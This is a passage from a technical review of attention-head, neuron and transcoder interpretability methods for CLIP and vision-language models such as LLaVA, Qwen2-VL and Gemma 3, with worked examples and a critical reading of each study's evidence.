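*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) analyses heads without relying on a set of images. It splits each head's $W_{VO}$ matrix into 64 pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes, and describes each direction with a few concepts. This can separate several roles within one head. In head 8 of layer 23, for instance, the strongest direction matched "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

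The names still depend on the available concepts. If a direction means "a red apple" and the pool contains only "red" and "apple", the closest match loses half the meaning, so Gentile and colleagues allow combinations. The weights alone also can't show how much a direction contributed for a particular image, since that depends on the patches and the attention.

### Following neurons through later heads

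Counting only direct effects leaves out nearly everything that the MLPs do. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, extended the split by one step. An MLP neuron writes in a fixed direction $w$ at each position, with a strength $p$ that depends on the image. Later heads copy some of this to the class token. Adding up these routes gives the neuron's second-order effect:

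$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\; P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w^{l,n}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 at a dog patch, and a later head gives that patch 0.3 of its attention. If the head's matrices turn the neuron's output direction into a vector whose dot product with the text embedding of "dog" is 0.5, the neuron's contribution through this head and patch adds 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the dot product between the image and text embeddings, before CLIP divides by the embeddings' lengths.

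In a 12-layer CLIP model, these effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers that contribute most of the embedding. Each neuron had a substantial effect on fewer than 2% of images, and that effect lay roughly along a single direction in the shared space, so a small set of texts could describe it. The descriptions often mixed unrelated things. For example, one neuron pushed the embedding towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

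Gandelsman and colleagues tested the descriptions by using them to fool CLIP. They looked for words that important neurons linked to a wrong class, then generated pictures of the right class that also contained the things those words named. Between 5% and 23% of the pictures fooled the model, depending on the pair of classes. That success rate is modest, but it is well above the rate of at most about 1% when they started from random neurons.

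They also compared second-order effects with ordinary ablation. Averaging out the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 left accuracy at 29.6%, while averaging out the neurons' activations and running the rest of the model left it at 52.3%. They attribute the gap to self-repair, in which later components make up for what is missing. The second-order figure therefore helps show what the neurons normally contribute, but it overstates how much the model's accuracy depends on them.

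The formula also omits some of a neuron's indirect effects. A neuron can change where later heads attend by altering their queries and keys, and it can affect other neurons. These steps aren't linear, so including all such effects would require running the model.

### Beyond CLIP's vision transformer

The split is harder for other image encoders, because many have no text encoder to supply descriptions and some pool or merge patches partway through. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, automated the split with a program that works backwards from the final vector, divides every linear operation into its parts, and stops at any nonlinear one.

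To get descriptions, they trained a linear map for each component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding of the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, so that it doesn't amplify some features more than others.

The translation is rough. The team could check it on DeiT, a model trained to classify ImageNet images, by comparing the translated names with names taken from DeiT's own classifier. On average, only 18.5% of a component's top ten names matched exactly, compared with 8% when the team used one map for all components.

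Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that a component often encodes several features and often shares a feature with other components. In the larger models Swin and MaxViT, individual components responded only weakly to any feature. They therefore score every component for every feature instead of labeling each component. Removing ten components that scored high for location raised accuracy on the worst-performing Waterbirds group in all six models they tried. In DeiT, it rose from 73.3% to 81.5%.

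The ResNet versions of CLIP pose a harder problem. Each block adds its output to the running total and then sets negative values to zero, so the final vector is no longer a sum of what the layers wrote. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split only the last step, in which attention heads pool the final layer's neurons into the embedding. Their unit is a pair of one neuron and one head:

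$$r^{n,h}(I) = \sum_i \alpha_i^{h}\, z_i^{n}\, W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

Here $z_i^n$ is neuron $n$'s activation at position $i$, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of head $h$'s matrix that belongs to that neuron. This row is the same for every image, so the output of each neuron-head pair lies along one direction. Replacing each pair's output with a single direction left accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. Averaging out the least important 80% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only about 5%.

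Neuron-head pairs can be more specific than neurons alone. One neuron responded to butterflies, and its pairing with head 21 responded to butterflies on clothing. The automatic description of that pair included "butterfly" but nothing about clothes, so the researchers had to look at pictures to find the difference. Some pairs still respond to several unrelated things. On PASCAL Context, a test of outlining many kinds of objects, combining neuron and head maps gave an overlap of 26.2%. The best earlier ResNet method they tested reached 22.8%, and a leading method on CLIP's vision transformer reached 40.1%.

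Methods that start from the class token may also need changes for newer contrastive models. SigLIP-2 has no class token and uses a learned query to pool the patch vectors, as *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains, so they have to start from that pooling step instead.

### Why the split isn't exact for a model that writes text

CLIP's score comes almost directly from the sum of the heads' outputs. LLaVA-1.5 contains a CLIP vision transformer, but it sends the encoder's patch vectors through a nonlinear projector and then the 32 layers of a language model, so its answers can't be divided among the encoder's heads in the same way.

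Each patch vector is still a sum of contributions from the encoder's heads and MLPs, but applying a nonlinear function to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each term and adding the outputs. Suppose a later step computes $f(x) = \max(0, x - 1)$, and two encoder heads each contribute 1 to its input. Together they give $f(2) = 1$, but separately each gives $f(1) = 0$, so the arithmetic alone doesn't determine each head's share of the output. One could divide the credit equally, as Shapley values do here, which gives each head 1/2. One could instead measure how much the output falls when each head is removed, which gives each head 1.

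The logit of "brown" splits exactly among the language model's heads and MLPs if the final normalisation is held fixed. But that split leaves out the encoder's heads, and it credits a visual token only with the information that attention carries directly from it to the last position. If the colour first passes from the dog's patches to the words of the question, the words get the credit. Image information mostly took that route in Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' experiments, so a direct split could give the whole image a score near zero even when the answer depends on it.

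The method of naming heads carries over more easily to generative models. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) apply an algorithm much like TextSpan to these models, using the rows of the output matrix as the pool, so each head is described by a list of vocabulary entries such as "December" and "July". To test the names, they reverse the sign of selected heads' outputs and let the model continue. As they point out, this changes both what the heads write directly and what later layers do with it.

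## Which attention heads carry image information into the answer?

A head can help LLaVA answer "brown" by adding directly to that word's logit, or by moving information that a later head or MLP uses. Yu and Ananiadou measured only the direct contribution. Kim and colleagues estimated each head's total effect by ablating hundreds of heads at once.

### Heads that add to the answer directly

Yu and Ananiadou score an attention head by how much the answer's log-probability rises when they add the head's output to the residual stream. They score each position within a head the same way, adding only the part of the output copied from that position. The position scores don't sum to the head's score because log-probability isn't linear.

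For the same reason, a head's score depends on what earlier layers have done. Suppose two heads each raise the logit of "brown" by 1 and leave every other logit alone. The earlier head scores 0.98 if "brown" has a probability of 0.01 before it acts, but the later head scores only 0.07 if that probability has already reached 0.9. Late heads can therefore look unimportant even when they raise the logit as much as earlier heads do.

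Yu and Ananiadou compared questions about 1,000 animal photographs with a text version, in which a sentence such as "Dog is brown" replaced the image. In the text version, the position of the colour word accounted for 99.82% of the total increase. In an image, the same information is spread over many patches, so they studied the 20 highest-scoring positions. The correct colour ranked far above a random one in the values decoded at these positions.

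That result is partly circular, since they had picked those positions for raising the probability of the correct colour. The correct colour was also only about 9% more probable than a random colour, compared with 13 times as probable in the text version. The animal's name is a better check, because it was not used to choose the positions. The vectors that the heads read there decoded to the right animal with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.318, against 0.0004 for a different animal.

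Eight of LLaVA's ten most important heads for photographs were also in its top ten for text, and eight of its top ten for text were in the top ten of Vicuna before its training on images. The largest change was in head 6 of layer 19, whose share of the total importance rose from 6.2% for text to 19.4% for photographs. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that training on images strengthened heads that the language model could already use to answer colour questions.

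The overlap may be weaker evidence about vision than that conclusion suggests. Every version of the task ends with a colour word, and the score finds heads that write this word at the last position. It would miss heads that retrieve image information earlier, and these heads could differ completely between photographs and text.

Yu and Ananiadou preferred their maps to average attention after inspecting examples by eye. In one example, LLaVA wrongly answered "red" when asked for the colour of the bottle on the left. The score was highest at the bottom of that bottle, so they concluded that the model had used too few of the relevant patches and had not confused left with right. This reading is sensible, but they could have tested it by recolouring each bottle in turn.

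Work on counting suggests that a purely direct score can miss important heads. *Counting Circuits* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of ablating them and also decoded their outputs into words. Some important heads wrote the correct number although they gave the image relatively little attention. Others gave more than half their attention to the image and picked out the relevant objects, but their outputs didn't encode a number. A direct score for the word "three" would identify the heads that write the number but could be close to zero for those that pick out the objects. The division is approximate, because a head counted as writing the number if the correct one came first in just over 10% of cases.

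### Why ablating one head at a time fails

The obvious way to include indirect effects is to disable a head and run the rest of the model. Kim and colleagues did this by replacing a head's keys and values for the visual tokens with averages over 100 COCO images. The head can still process the text normally, so the test measures only the effect of the information it gets from the image.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this rarely identified an important head. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's logit. Kim and colleagues suggest that many heads contribute and that others compensate when one is missing.

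Suppose two heads back each other up, so that the output is 1 if either is intact and 0 if both are ablated. As with the two identical dogs, ablating either one alone changes nothing, and both heads score zero.

One can avoid this by measuring all four combinations and fitting a straight-line model to them:

| Head A | Head B | Output | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated | Ablated | 0 | 0.25 |
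| Intact | Ablated | 1 | 0.75 |
| Ablated | Intact | 1 | 0.75 |
| Intact | Intact | 1 | 1.25 |

The best fit gives each head a coefficient of 0.5, with an intercept of 0.25. It explains 67% of the variation in the output ($R^2 = 0.67$). The fit is imperfect because a sum can't represent "either one is enough", but it still credits both heads.

### Estimating every head's effect together

Kim and colleagues' head attribution applies this idea to a whole model. They adapted it from component attribution, which Shah, Ilyas and Madry introduced in 2024. For each image, the procedure is:

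1. Choose 75% of the model's heads at random and ablate them.
2. Run the model and record the logit of its original answer. Subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, then rescale so that the result is 0 with every head ablated and 1 with every head intact.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Fit a linear regression to 80% of the runs and test it on the rest.

With $x_n = 1$ if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated, the regression is

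$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

The coefficient $\theta_n$ is the head's estimated contribution. It includes indirect effects, because the later layers run normally on whatever the remaining heads supply.

The coefficients depend on the share of heads ablated. In the two-head example, head A makes a difference only when head B is missing. If each head is missing in 75% of the runs, each gets a coefficient of 0.75 instead of 0.5. At 12.5%, each gets only 0.125, close to the zero from ablating one head at a time. Heavy ablation therefore makes backup heads easier to detect. When Kim and colleagues varied the ablated share from 12.5% to 87.5%, the rankings were consistently better above 50%.

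Heavy ablation has the opposite effect on heads that work only as a pair. Suppose the output is 1 if both heads are intact and 0 otherwise. Ablating either head from the full model drops the output to 0, but at 75% ablation each head gets a coefficient of only 0.25, because its partner is usually ablated too. At 50%, heads that back each other up and heads that must work together all get 0.5, so the coefficients alone don't show which arrangement the model uses.

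### What head attribution found

The experiments used a single task, naming the main object in a photograph in one word. Kim and colleagues chose 200 COCO images for which the model had answered correctly and tested ten models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families.

The average $R^2$ on the held-out runs was between 0.77 and 0.92, depending on the model. So a plain sum of head contributions predicts the logit well, at least when most heads are missing. It may do worse for the intact model. In the backup example at 75% ablation, the regression has an $R^2$ of 0.86 but predicts an output of 1.56 with both heads intact, when the true output is 1.

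Kim and colleagues therefore tested the ranking directly. To measure faithfulness, they ablated every head, then restored heads from the highest coefficient down until the normalised logit passed 0.8. To measure completeness, they removed the top heads from the full model until the logit fell below 0.2. Head attribution needed fewer heads in both tests than random selection, image attention or single ablation. It had some advantage in the faithfulness test, which resembles the runs used for fitting because most heads are missing in both. The completeness test is more independent because it starts from the intact model.

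Every model needed many more heads for completeness than for faithfulness, and the gap widened in larger models. Backup heads would produce this pattern, because restoring one is enough to recover the output, but eliminating the output requires removing them all.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues, by contrast, found that very few heads mattered for naming or locating an object. They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through each component. Some of the disagreement may come from the type of test. If two heads back each other up and both are disabled, restoring either one recovers the whole output, so a restoration test can make a single head look decisive. Kim and colleagues also place LLaVA's important heads mainly in the middle and later layers, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues place them in the early-to-middle layers. The tasks differed too, since Schaumlöffel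 and colleagues asked for a list of all the objects.

Kim and colleagues found that some heads mattered for nearly every image and others only for certain objects. Photographs of the same object produced similar sets of coefficients even when its size and position varied, and the coefficients for related objects tended to cluster together. The pattern also held for sketches and clip art. Rewording the question in nine ways changed the coefficients little, and their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.95.

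One explanation is that the model has particular heads for reading particular kinds of object. Another is that these heads help to produce particular kinds of word, since the target logit is "dog" for every picture of a dog and "boat" for every picture of a boat. Decoding the heads' outputs supports a link to the answer. For example, head 5 in layer 20 produced "dog" and "dogs" for a dog, and "bread" and "cookies" for a doughnut, so its output evidently relates to more than one kind of object. One could separate the two explanations by keeping the picture of the dog and asking for something else, such as its colour.

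### Is a head that attends to the image important?

A head's coefficient did not clearly correlate with its attention to the image in any of the ten models. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended heavily to the image but contributed almost nothing to the answer.

This is good evidence against ranking heads by total image attention, but it leaves open whether a more careful attention score would work. Kim and colleagues averaged each head's attention over all the text positions, about 20 in LLaVA's prompt, although their later experiment found that image information enters at only a few of them. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, report that changing the positions used for scores of this type typically replaced about half of the top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Attending to the right image also doesn't guarantee that a head's output identifies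 it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, found that only 35 to 47 of the 100 heads that best attended to the relevant image were also among the 100 whose outputs best identified it.

### Which words receive the image information?

Kim and colleagues next kept only the smallest set of heads that restored 80% of the logit, then blocked image information from reaching one text position at a time. Only the last token before the answer and parts of the marker that introduces the assistant's reply mattered. Allowing image information to reach only these positions preserved 97.7% of the logit in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but less in some other models, with 82% in both InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

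These percentages are relative to the logit that the selected heads restored, not to the full model's logit. If those heads restored exactly 80% of the original logit, 97.7% of that is about 78% of the original.

The words of the question received almost no image information, which seems to contradict the experiments by Zhang and Kaduri and their colleagues. Kim and colleagues think the question's meaning first moves to the final positions, where certain heads bring in the matching image information. The type of question may explain much of the difference. "What is the main object?" doesn't name anything that the model could compare with the picture, while many of Zhang and colleagues' questions listed the possible answers.

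The reduced set of heads may also explain some of it. Kim and colleagues had already cut off the image from every head outside that set, so their test couldn't detect any backup route through the question's words that uses other heads. If several late positions take in image information, that would also help explain why LLaVA still did fairly well when Neo and colleagues blocked only the final position from the object, because the marker just before that position would still have had access to the image.

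### Which visual tokens supply it?

The same regression works for visual tokens. For each image, Kim and colleagues ablated a random 75% of the tokens, repeated this 10,000 times, and estimated how much each token contributed through the selected heads and text positions. They did this only for the LLaVA models, whose tokens keep the layout of the image.

Most of the important tokens were on the main object, but only a few of the object's tokens mattered. Some of this sparseness could come from the method, because the regression penalty pushes small coefficients to zero. The object's tokens may also be redundant, since a handful of patches on a dog may be enough to name it.

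In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention correlated with token importance at 0.70, a much better result than the one for heads. This figure doesn't apply to an ordinary attention map, because Kim and colleagues weighted each head's attention by the head's coefficient and each text position's attention by the effect of blocking that position. Attention seems to be a fairly good guide to the relevant patches once an analyst knows which heads and positions to look at, but finding those took the 10,000 ablations.

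Many highly attended tokens contributed little. Attention sinks are one likely reason, and some tokens may also hold information that doesn't help to name the object. Surprisingly, a few background tokens contributed a lot. Kim and colleagues suggest that the image encoder stores information about the whole scene in these tokens, or that the language model uses them as storage. Fan and colleagues' results make the first explanation doubtful for LLaVA's encoder. The background could also help identify the object, as water does for a boat.

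This analysis takes about 0.81 hours per image on a single GPU for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or roughly 160 hours for 200 images, far longer than Yu and Ananiadou's direct score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to tasks such as reasoning or locating objects. A sensible compromise would be to use the direct score for exploration and the regression only where indirect effects or backups matter.

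### Finding the heads for a chosen concept

Neither score explains what a head does across many images. Basile and colleagues' Head Pursuit, the method similar to TextSpan, is meant to do this with a list of vocabulary entries for each head. The logit lens is equivalent to one step of this method on a single example.

One method finds heads for a concept such as colour by measuring how much of the variation in each head's output can be explained using only colour words. It then changes the highest-ranking heads and compares the effect with that of changing ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

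In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing the sign of the outputs of 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from captions of Flickr30k photographs. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". The captions kept more than 80% of their original score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Multiplying the outputs of 32 selected heads by five raised the number of colour words by more than 60%. Both interventions also worked for words about feelings and quantities.

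Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If a head adds 0.6 to the logit of "pink", ablation lowers the logit by 0.6, but reversal lowers it by 1.2 because the head now subtracts 0.6. A large effect from reversal shows that an analyst can control the output through these heads, but the unmodified model may depend on them less than the effect suggests. These heads clearly influence whether LLaVA mentions colour, but the extra colour words may be wrong, so their appearance doesn't show that the heads carry the right colour from the photograph.

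Classification gives more direct evidence about visual content, because the answer has to match the image. Reversing 16 heads chosen for each dataset cut LLaVA's accuracy to 28% of its original level on handwritten digits and to 1% on traffic signs. On textures, accuracy stayed at 94% and fell substantially only when 32 heads were reversed.

Reversing the heads chosen for one dataset often affected accuracy on similar datasets. Reversing those for house numbers cut accuracy on handwritten digits to 12%, while reversing those for satellite images left it unchanged. Reversing the digit heads also cut traffic-sign accuracy to 53%, and Basile and colleagues suggest this is because digits and traffic signs share heads for recognising numbers. But reversing the heads for one of the satellite datasets cut traffic-sign accuracy to 61%, so traffic-sign recognition may just be easy to disrupt.

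### Probing heads for perception and reasoning

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for heads that serve broader functions. Their dataset, CogVision, breaks 1,409 questions into 5,744 steps, which GPT-4.1 wrote and people checked. Each step has one of eight labels, such as recognising basic visual features, recalling visual knowledge, mathematical reasoning or inference.

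For every head and function, a probe was trained to tell from the head's output whether the model was performing that function or another. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7% of heads gave a probe accuracy above 90%. The probe also received the average output of all heads in the layer, so a high score may partly reflect the layer rather than the individual head.

To check whether the model uses these heads, Jiang and colleagues masked the top 10% for each function by shrinking their outputs almost to zero. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this left accuracy on inference steps at 1%, compared with 85% after masking the same number of random heads. Accuracy on basic visual features was 13%, compared with 71%. For recalling visual knowledge and extracting information from text, the difference from random heads wasn't statistically significant in this model.

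An accuracy near zero could mean that the model has lost one function or most of its ability to answer. For example, masking the heads for recalling language knowledge lowered performance on later mathematical steps from 100% to 17%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a hierarchy in which reasoning depends on simpler functions, but it could equally mean that these heads are needed for almost everything. Masking the heads for the function being tested generally harmed performance more than masking those for another function, which favours Jiang and colleagues' interpretation.

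The results on other benchmarks were much less consistent. Jiang and colleagues masked the heads for recognising objects and scenes on OK-VQA, whose questions require knowledge from outside the image, and the mathematical heads on CLEVR-Math, which has arithmetic questions about simple shapes. The table gives percentage accuracy on 200 questions from each benchmark.

| Model | OK-VQA before | OK-VQA after | CLEVR-Math before | CLEVR-Math after |
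|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 | 7 | 94 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 | 55 | 70 | 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 | 44 | 20 | 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 | 53 | 93 | 13 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 21 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 20 | 21 | 14 | 13 |

Accuracy dropped sharply on OK-VQA only in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and on CLEVR-Math only in that model and InternVL3-8B, although the paper describes a significant drop across all models. In the other models, either the probes found heads that weren't necessary for these questions or other heads took over their role. The Gemma models also had low accuracy to begin with, so it couldn't fall much.

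Strengthening the heads had little effect on accuracy. Jiang and colleagues shifted each head's output towards its average for correct answers and away from its average for wrong ones. In their main example, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on recalling visual knowledge rose from 88.5% to 91.7%, which is three more correct answers on 96 test questions. Changes on outside benchmarks ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of three points.

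### Changing heads to reduce hallucination

A more practical test is whether changing selected heads can fix a known fault. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, tried this with captions that mention objects missing from the photograph. They first compared how much each head attended to the image around hallucinated object words and around correct ones. Then they ablated heads one at a time, including some that the attention comparison hadn't picked out, and measured the change in the hallucinated words' log-probability. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effects. The list is probably incomplete, because ablating one head at a time could have missed heads whose role other heads can take over.

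They trained small adjustments to these heads' query, key and value weights, which taught LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer COCO's human-written captions to its own hallucinated ones. They also added a check during generation that lowers the logits of all object words if the 32 heads together give the image less than 8% of their attention. The penalty is ten times the shortfall, so at 3% attention it is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

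On 400 new photographs, the training and the attention check together cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 37% to 23%. The training alone brought it to 26.5%, and the attention check alone to 31%. To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues repeated the training on random heads from the same layers. On a separate set of 200 photographs, 40% of captions contained a hallucination after training random heads, about the same as without training, compared with 10% after training the selected heads. Training the selected heads clearly affected the captions more. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the same training left hallucinations in 10% of captions on this set but 26.5% on the larger one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

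The captions also became much shorter, falling from 61 words to 30 on average, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. The human-written captions used in training are short, so the selected heads may have been especially good at learning brevity. Length alone has a large effect on the hallucination rate. Reducing the unmodified model's limit from 80 tokens to 64 lowered the rate from 36.5% to 28%, more than half of the improvement the full method achieved.

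Shorter captions probably don't explain the entire drop in hallucination. With a limit of 128 tokens, the modified model wrote 44 words on average and hallucinated in 21.5% of captions. With a limit of 64 tokens, the unmodified model wrote 50 words on average and hallucinated in 28%. Sandhu and colleagues say the most important missing control is a comparison of captions with fully matched lengths, judged by people.

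## What do neurons, learned features and circuits add to heads?

Even a complete ranking of attention heads would leave out much of how a model reaches its answer, because the MLPs also contribute to the answer. Mann and colleagues found that MLPs can supply more than half of a layer's update.

A head can also take part in several tasks, in which case a high score doesn't show which job it was doing. *Counting Circuits* listed the 20 most important heads for counting and for several other visual tasks. The counting list shared at least 10 heads with the list for each reasoning-heavy task (an overlap of more than 33%, measured as heads on both lists divided by heads on either).

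A list of heads also doesn't show how they connect. Two heads with equal scores might back each other up, or one might pass information to the other.

### From neurons to learned features

Single neurons are a smaller unit than heads, but a neuron often responds to unrelated things. One CLIP neuron, for example, is linked to both "yacht" and "cabriolet". The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts share neurons.

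A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate them. It takes a vector $x$ from inside the model, computes a long list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds the vector from the few that aren't zero:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature. The function $\sigma$ keeps the activations sparse, for example by setting all but the 50 largest to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. The vector at a patch on a dog might equal 3 times a "fur" direction plus 2 times a "brown" direction, plus some error. Researchers don't choose the features in advance but name them after training by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

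An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that this makes the direct connection between two transcoder features linear when the attention patterns are held fixed, so one can calculate how much one feature contributes to another.

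The usual measure of error for both is the fraction of variance unexplained. It is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average.

### Building a circuit for one prompt

Yang and colleagues used transcoders to trace circuits in Gemma-3-4B. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLPs, on text, captioned photographs and visual questions. Each has about 164,000 features, and at most 48 can be active at one position.
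2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model. For each MLP, add an "error node" to the graph for whatever the transcoder missed.
3. Run the prompt, then freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence. This usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features.
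6. Work out by hand what the features represent, and group similar ones into a single node.
7. Change some of the features and see how the output changes.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a "virtual weight":

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $d_s$ is the direction that the source writes, $e_t$ is the direction that the target detects, and $J$ describes how the frozen attention and residual connections carry a vector from one to the other. Suppose a "hand" feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 on a "five" feature. Its edge is then 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If another feature contributes −0.3 and an error node contributes 0.4, the total input to "five" is 2.1. Almost a fifth of that total comes from the error node, which no feature explains.

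The method needs a lot of compute. One graph takes 20 minutes on a single GPU, and finding the inputs that activate about 1,000 of its features takes another 20 GPU-hours.

Yang and colleagues plot the reconstruction error as a curve for each layer. Transcoders trained on text and images had lower error than those trained on text alone, especially in the middle layers. But Yang and colleagues measured each kind on its own type of data, so the comparison doesn't show how badly a text-only transcoder would do on visual tokens. For the same model, the smaller transcoders in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) left 4.9% of the variance unexplained on average.

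Even errors that small can accumulate over 34 layers. Yang and colleagues don't report two figures that would be more useful: how often the replacement model gives the same answer as the original, and how much of the influence in a graph passes through error nodes. For small text models, *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical replacement score of about 0.8, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence passes through features instead of error nodes.

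### Why the model counted five fingers

Given a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", Gemma answered 5. The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 1 and 7.

In the graph, Yang and colleagues found a direct route from the image to features for the number five and then to the answer "5". A feature for both the look of a hand and the number five seemed to drive this route. They found no feature for "six" or for six objects. Some features for the number two were also active in the upper layers, perhaps because hands usually come in pairs. So the model seems to have recognised a hand and answered with the usual number of fingers, without counting them.

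This explanation is plausible and more specific than any heat map could be. A heat map would probably highlight the hand, but a model that counted correctly would also have to use that region.

The evidence for this circuit is much weaker than the diagram suggests, because Yang and colleagues report no intervention on it. An obvious test would be to switch off the hand-with-five feature and check whether the logit of "5" falls. If it didn't, the model would have to be getting "5" from somewhere else.

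The missing "six" feature is also weak evidence. The graph traces back only from the most probable next words, using as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. If "5" alone covered 95%, a feature that supported only "6" would have no path to the traced output, so it wouldn't appear in the graph even if it was active. The transcoders might also never have learned such a feature.

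Yang and colleagues aren't quite consistent about the cause. Their main text describes visual features for "6" as suppressed, but their appendix says they found none. They lean towards the image encoder as the cause, partly because they did find features for groups of three objects in a simple addition problem, so some information about number evidently gets through. They also allow that the language model may fail to use evidence it receives.

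The best causal evidence comes from another case, in which Gemma completed "This is the planet" for a picture of Mars. When Yang and colleagues suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and switched on those they had found for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. This shows that the chosen features can control the answer in at least one example. It doesn't establish that every edge in the diagram is right, because the Earth features could have reached the output by other routes. A success rate over many pairs of images, with random features as a control, would be much more convincing.

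### What the graph leaves out

All the interventions ran on the replacement model, so a result might not hold for Gemma itself. This seems fairly easy to check, because an intervention just adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, and one could add the same vector in Gemma.

Frozen attention is a more serious problem. The graph shows what moved along the attention patterns, but not why the heads attended where they did, which is often what one wants to explain when the question is about an image. If the word "fingers" makes a head attend to the hand, the graph doesn't attribute that attention to the word. Draye and colleagues list frozen attention among the open problems for text models too.

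Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, offer a partial solution. They identified features in LLaVA-MORE, a LLaVA model built on Llama 3.1, that became more active for questions about spatial relations. They then used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, to find the heads that activate these features. A small group of heads in the middle layers accounted for much of the effect. This connects features to heads but doesn't explain what determines where those heads attend.

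The graph also begins with the 256 visual tokens that the language model receives, so it can't show where SigLIP, Gemma 3's image encoder, might lose information about the sixth finger.

People decide what the features mean and which ones belong together, so two teams might draw different circuits from the same graph. To make the features for the sea otter picture easier to interpret, Yang and colleagues ran them on 30 more pictures of sea otters. That is reasonable, but it makes people more likely to label a feature "sea otter" when it responds to wet fur in general.

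The labels for visual features also depend partly on attention maps, which the method is meant to go beyond. To see what a visual token might represent, Yang and colleagues draw a rollout map from the last layers of the image encoder, using only the most sharply focused heads. Like all rollout maps, these leave out the value vectors, and the team says they sometimes miss the relevant region. But the maps don't affect the edge weights, and the images that activate a feature provide separate evidence about its meaning.

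The graphs contain many near-duplicate visual features because each layer has its own transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder avoids some of this duplication by letting one feature contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. McDougall and colleagues' public release includes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

### Are transcoders better than autoencoders?

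Damianos and colleagues compared the two on Gemma-3-4B. They trained both to reconstruct MLP outputs, with 40,960 features per layer, and the errors were nearly equal at 0.049 for transcoders and 0.048 for SAEs. They then scored image patches by adding up

$$S = \sum_{l,i} f_i^{l}\,\big(d_i^{l} \cdot \nabla_{h^l}\, y\big)$$

where $f_i^l$ is a feature's activation, $d_i^l$ its direction, and $\nabla_{h^l}\,y$ the gradient of the chosen word's logit with respect to the MLP's output. In captions for Flickr30k photographs, they removed the ten highest-scoring patches. The patches that the transcoders picked were more relevant to the word, and removing them lowered its probability more.

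They support this with examples instead of averages, so it is hard to judge how often it holds. The formula also raises a doubt about their explanation that transcoders capture the computation while SAEs capture only its result. Summing $f_i d_i$ over all features gives the reconstructed MLP output minus a constant vector, and both methods reconstruct the same output almost equally well. If a patch's score is a plain sum over features, any difference between the two maps must come from the constants and the small reconstruction errors.

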